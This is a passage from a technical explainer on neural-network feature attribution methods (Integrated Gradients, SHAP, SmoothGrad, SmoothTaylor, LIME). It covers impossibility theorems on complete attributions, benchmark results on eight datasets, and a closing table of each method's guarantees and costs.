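The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over simple models. They take axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian, and prove that a complete attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the models. This holds if the baselines average zero, but fails for some other baselines that the printed conditions allow. For n = 2, the signs differ for 31 per cent of models when the baseline is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, but for only 2 per cent when it is always 0.8. A complete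 score is therefore a much better guide to local behaviour when the baseline is close to the input.

### Incomplete methods can fail too

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or SmoothTaylor, because none of them is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues present the gradient as succeeding at a sufficiently local task, such as telling whether small changes to a feature affect the output. Their formal statement needs an extra condition, because a model can be flat exactly at the input and steep just beside it. A sufficient condition is that slopes change at a rate of at most L and the neighbourhood is small compared with 1/L.

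SmoothGrad also separates F₁ from F₂ if the noise is small. With σ = 0.05, it returns 1 for F₁ and −0.95 for F₂, but with σ = 1 it returns 0.02 for F₂, which has the wrong sign. The construction behind the theorem also applies to SmoothGrad, because Gaussian noise always reaches beyond the neighbourhood, and bending the model there can produce any score. However, the model has to bend much more sharply. If a model falls at a slope of 1 between 0.9 and 1.1, its slopes outside that range would have to average about 43 for SmoothGrad with σ = 0.05 to give it the same score as F₁. For a complete method, a slope of only 11/9 was enough. A limit on the model's slopes can therefore make SmoothGrad reliable while IG is still no better than guessing.

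On linear models, by contrast, IG and SmoothGrad are more informative than SmoothTaylor. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover its exact slopes from either IG or SmoothGrad. SmoothTaylor's expected scores are zero for every linear model, so they can't distinguish 3x from −3x. If the theorem doesn't apply to a method because the method is incomplete, that isn't evidence that the method is reliable.

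### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and used 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

The first of two tasks was to predict from the score whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The second was to predict from the score's absolute value whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The methods were IG, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input).

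IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. The three local methods did much better on some tables, but not all. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The image results are a weak test of SmoothGrad because its noise had a standard deviation of about 0.32 (a variance of 0.1) on pixel values between 0 and 1. Three quarters of the noisy values for any pixel fell outside the range being tested. But the plain gradient did no better, so too much noise can't be the only reason for SmoothGrad's poor results. Changing a single pixel also has little effect on most predictions, and the results may not carry over to whole regions of an image.

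They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a loan model responds to income, one can change the income and run the model again. This takes many runs when several features change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, if the model's slopes are at most 1.

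### Completeness as accounting

A complete attribution divides the difference between two stated outputs. The theorem shows that the resulting scores don't describe local behaviour, and completeness doesn't guarantee that they do. For F₂, the score of 1 is correct because moving x from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1, even though the output would now fall if x rose further.

The same distinction appears in ordinary accounts. If a premium is 120 dollars higher than it would be without claims, a breakdown of the increase should add up to 120 dollars. A customer can check the total, and if it comes to 90, the breakdown is incomplete. Likewise, when a bank has to explain why its loss forecast changed between two runs, the breakdown should add up to the change. Neither breakdown predicts the effect of the next claim or the next change to the portfolio.

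This defence depends on stating the comparison. Sarpong and Commey include "Compared to what?" among the questions any attribution has to answer, and they recommend reporting the reference along with the scores. For example, "claims contributed 120 dollars" is incomplete without "compared with a customer who has none".

Completeness guarantees only the sum of the scores. If a single feature differs from the baseline, IG gives it the whole change in output, which is the effect of setting it back to its baseline value. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out that completeness alone doesn't ensure this, because a path that changes a feature and then returns it to its baseline value can still give that feature credit. When several features interact, the scores no longer equal the effects of resetting each one. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature back to 0 removes the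 entire output of 1, but IG gives each a score of ½. This split is a convention for sharing a joint effect and has to be justified by properties such as symmetry or proportionality.

### Another meaning of "complete"

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A ranking is "faithful" if it agrees with each model's own scores, "stable" if it is the same for every retrained model, and "complete" if it decides every pair of features. This sense of "complete", which is explained in a footnote, is unrelated to scores adding up, so the result is not the stronger version of Bilodeau's theorem that the title suggests.

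The proof is short. Suppose two features carry the same information, and one trained model relies mainly on the first while another relies mainly on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must give the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

This result doesn't separate path methods from noise methods. Take the models 2x₁ and 2x₂, trained on data in which the two features are always equal. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG and SmoothGrad both return (2, 0) for the first model and (0, 2) for the second. Adding more input noise doesn't change SmoothGrad's scores, because both models are linear. Caraker and colleagues instead average the scores over many retrained models, which here gives both features an equal score, (1, 1). Their average is steady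 for a similar reason to SmoothGrad's and has a similar drawback, since it no longer describes any one model.

They also write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible. That can't be right, because IG has both properties. The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that are complete and linear.

The table lists the main guarantees. B is the largest size of the output, and the limits for noise methods apply to expected scores.

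| Guarantee | Family | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to the output's change from the baseline | Path methods and averages over paths | Slopes exist along almost all of each path | The scores must change at least as much in total as the output |
| No score changes faster than M + wL/2 | IG | Smooth model with limited slopes | No guarantee at the kinks of a ReLU network |
| No score changes faster than 2K | Shapley value | Output never changes faster than K | Up to 2ⁿ outputs for an exact calculation |
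| Map changes at a rate of at most 0.97B/σ² | SmoothGrad | Bounded output | Describes the smoothed model, with no meaningful total |
| Scores are at most 0.97B in size | SmoothTaylor | Bounded output | Zero for every linear model |
| Complete scores with a limited rate of change | IG on the smoothed model | Bounded output | Complete only for the smoothed output |
| A pixel keeps its majority mark within a radius of σΨ⁻¹(τ) | Any method, after ranking pixels and averaging over noise | Enough noisy copies | No score sizes or totals, and a small radius |
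| Correct local slope | Plain gradient, or SmoothGrad with little noise | Slopes change slowly near the input | No account of larger changes |
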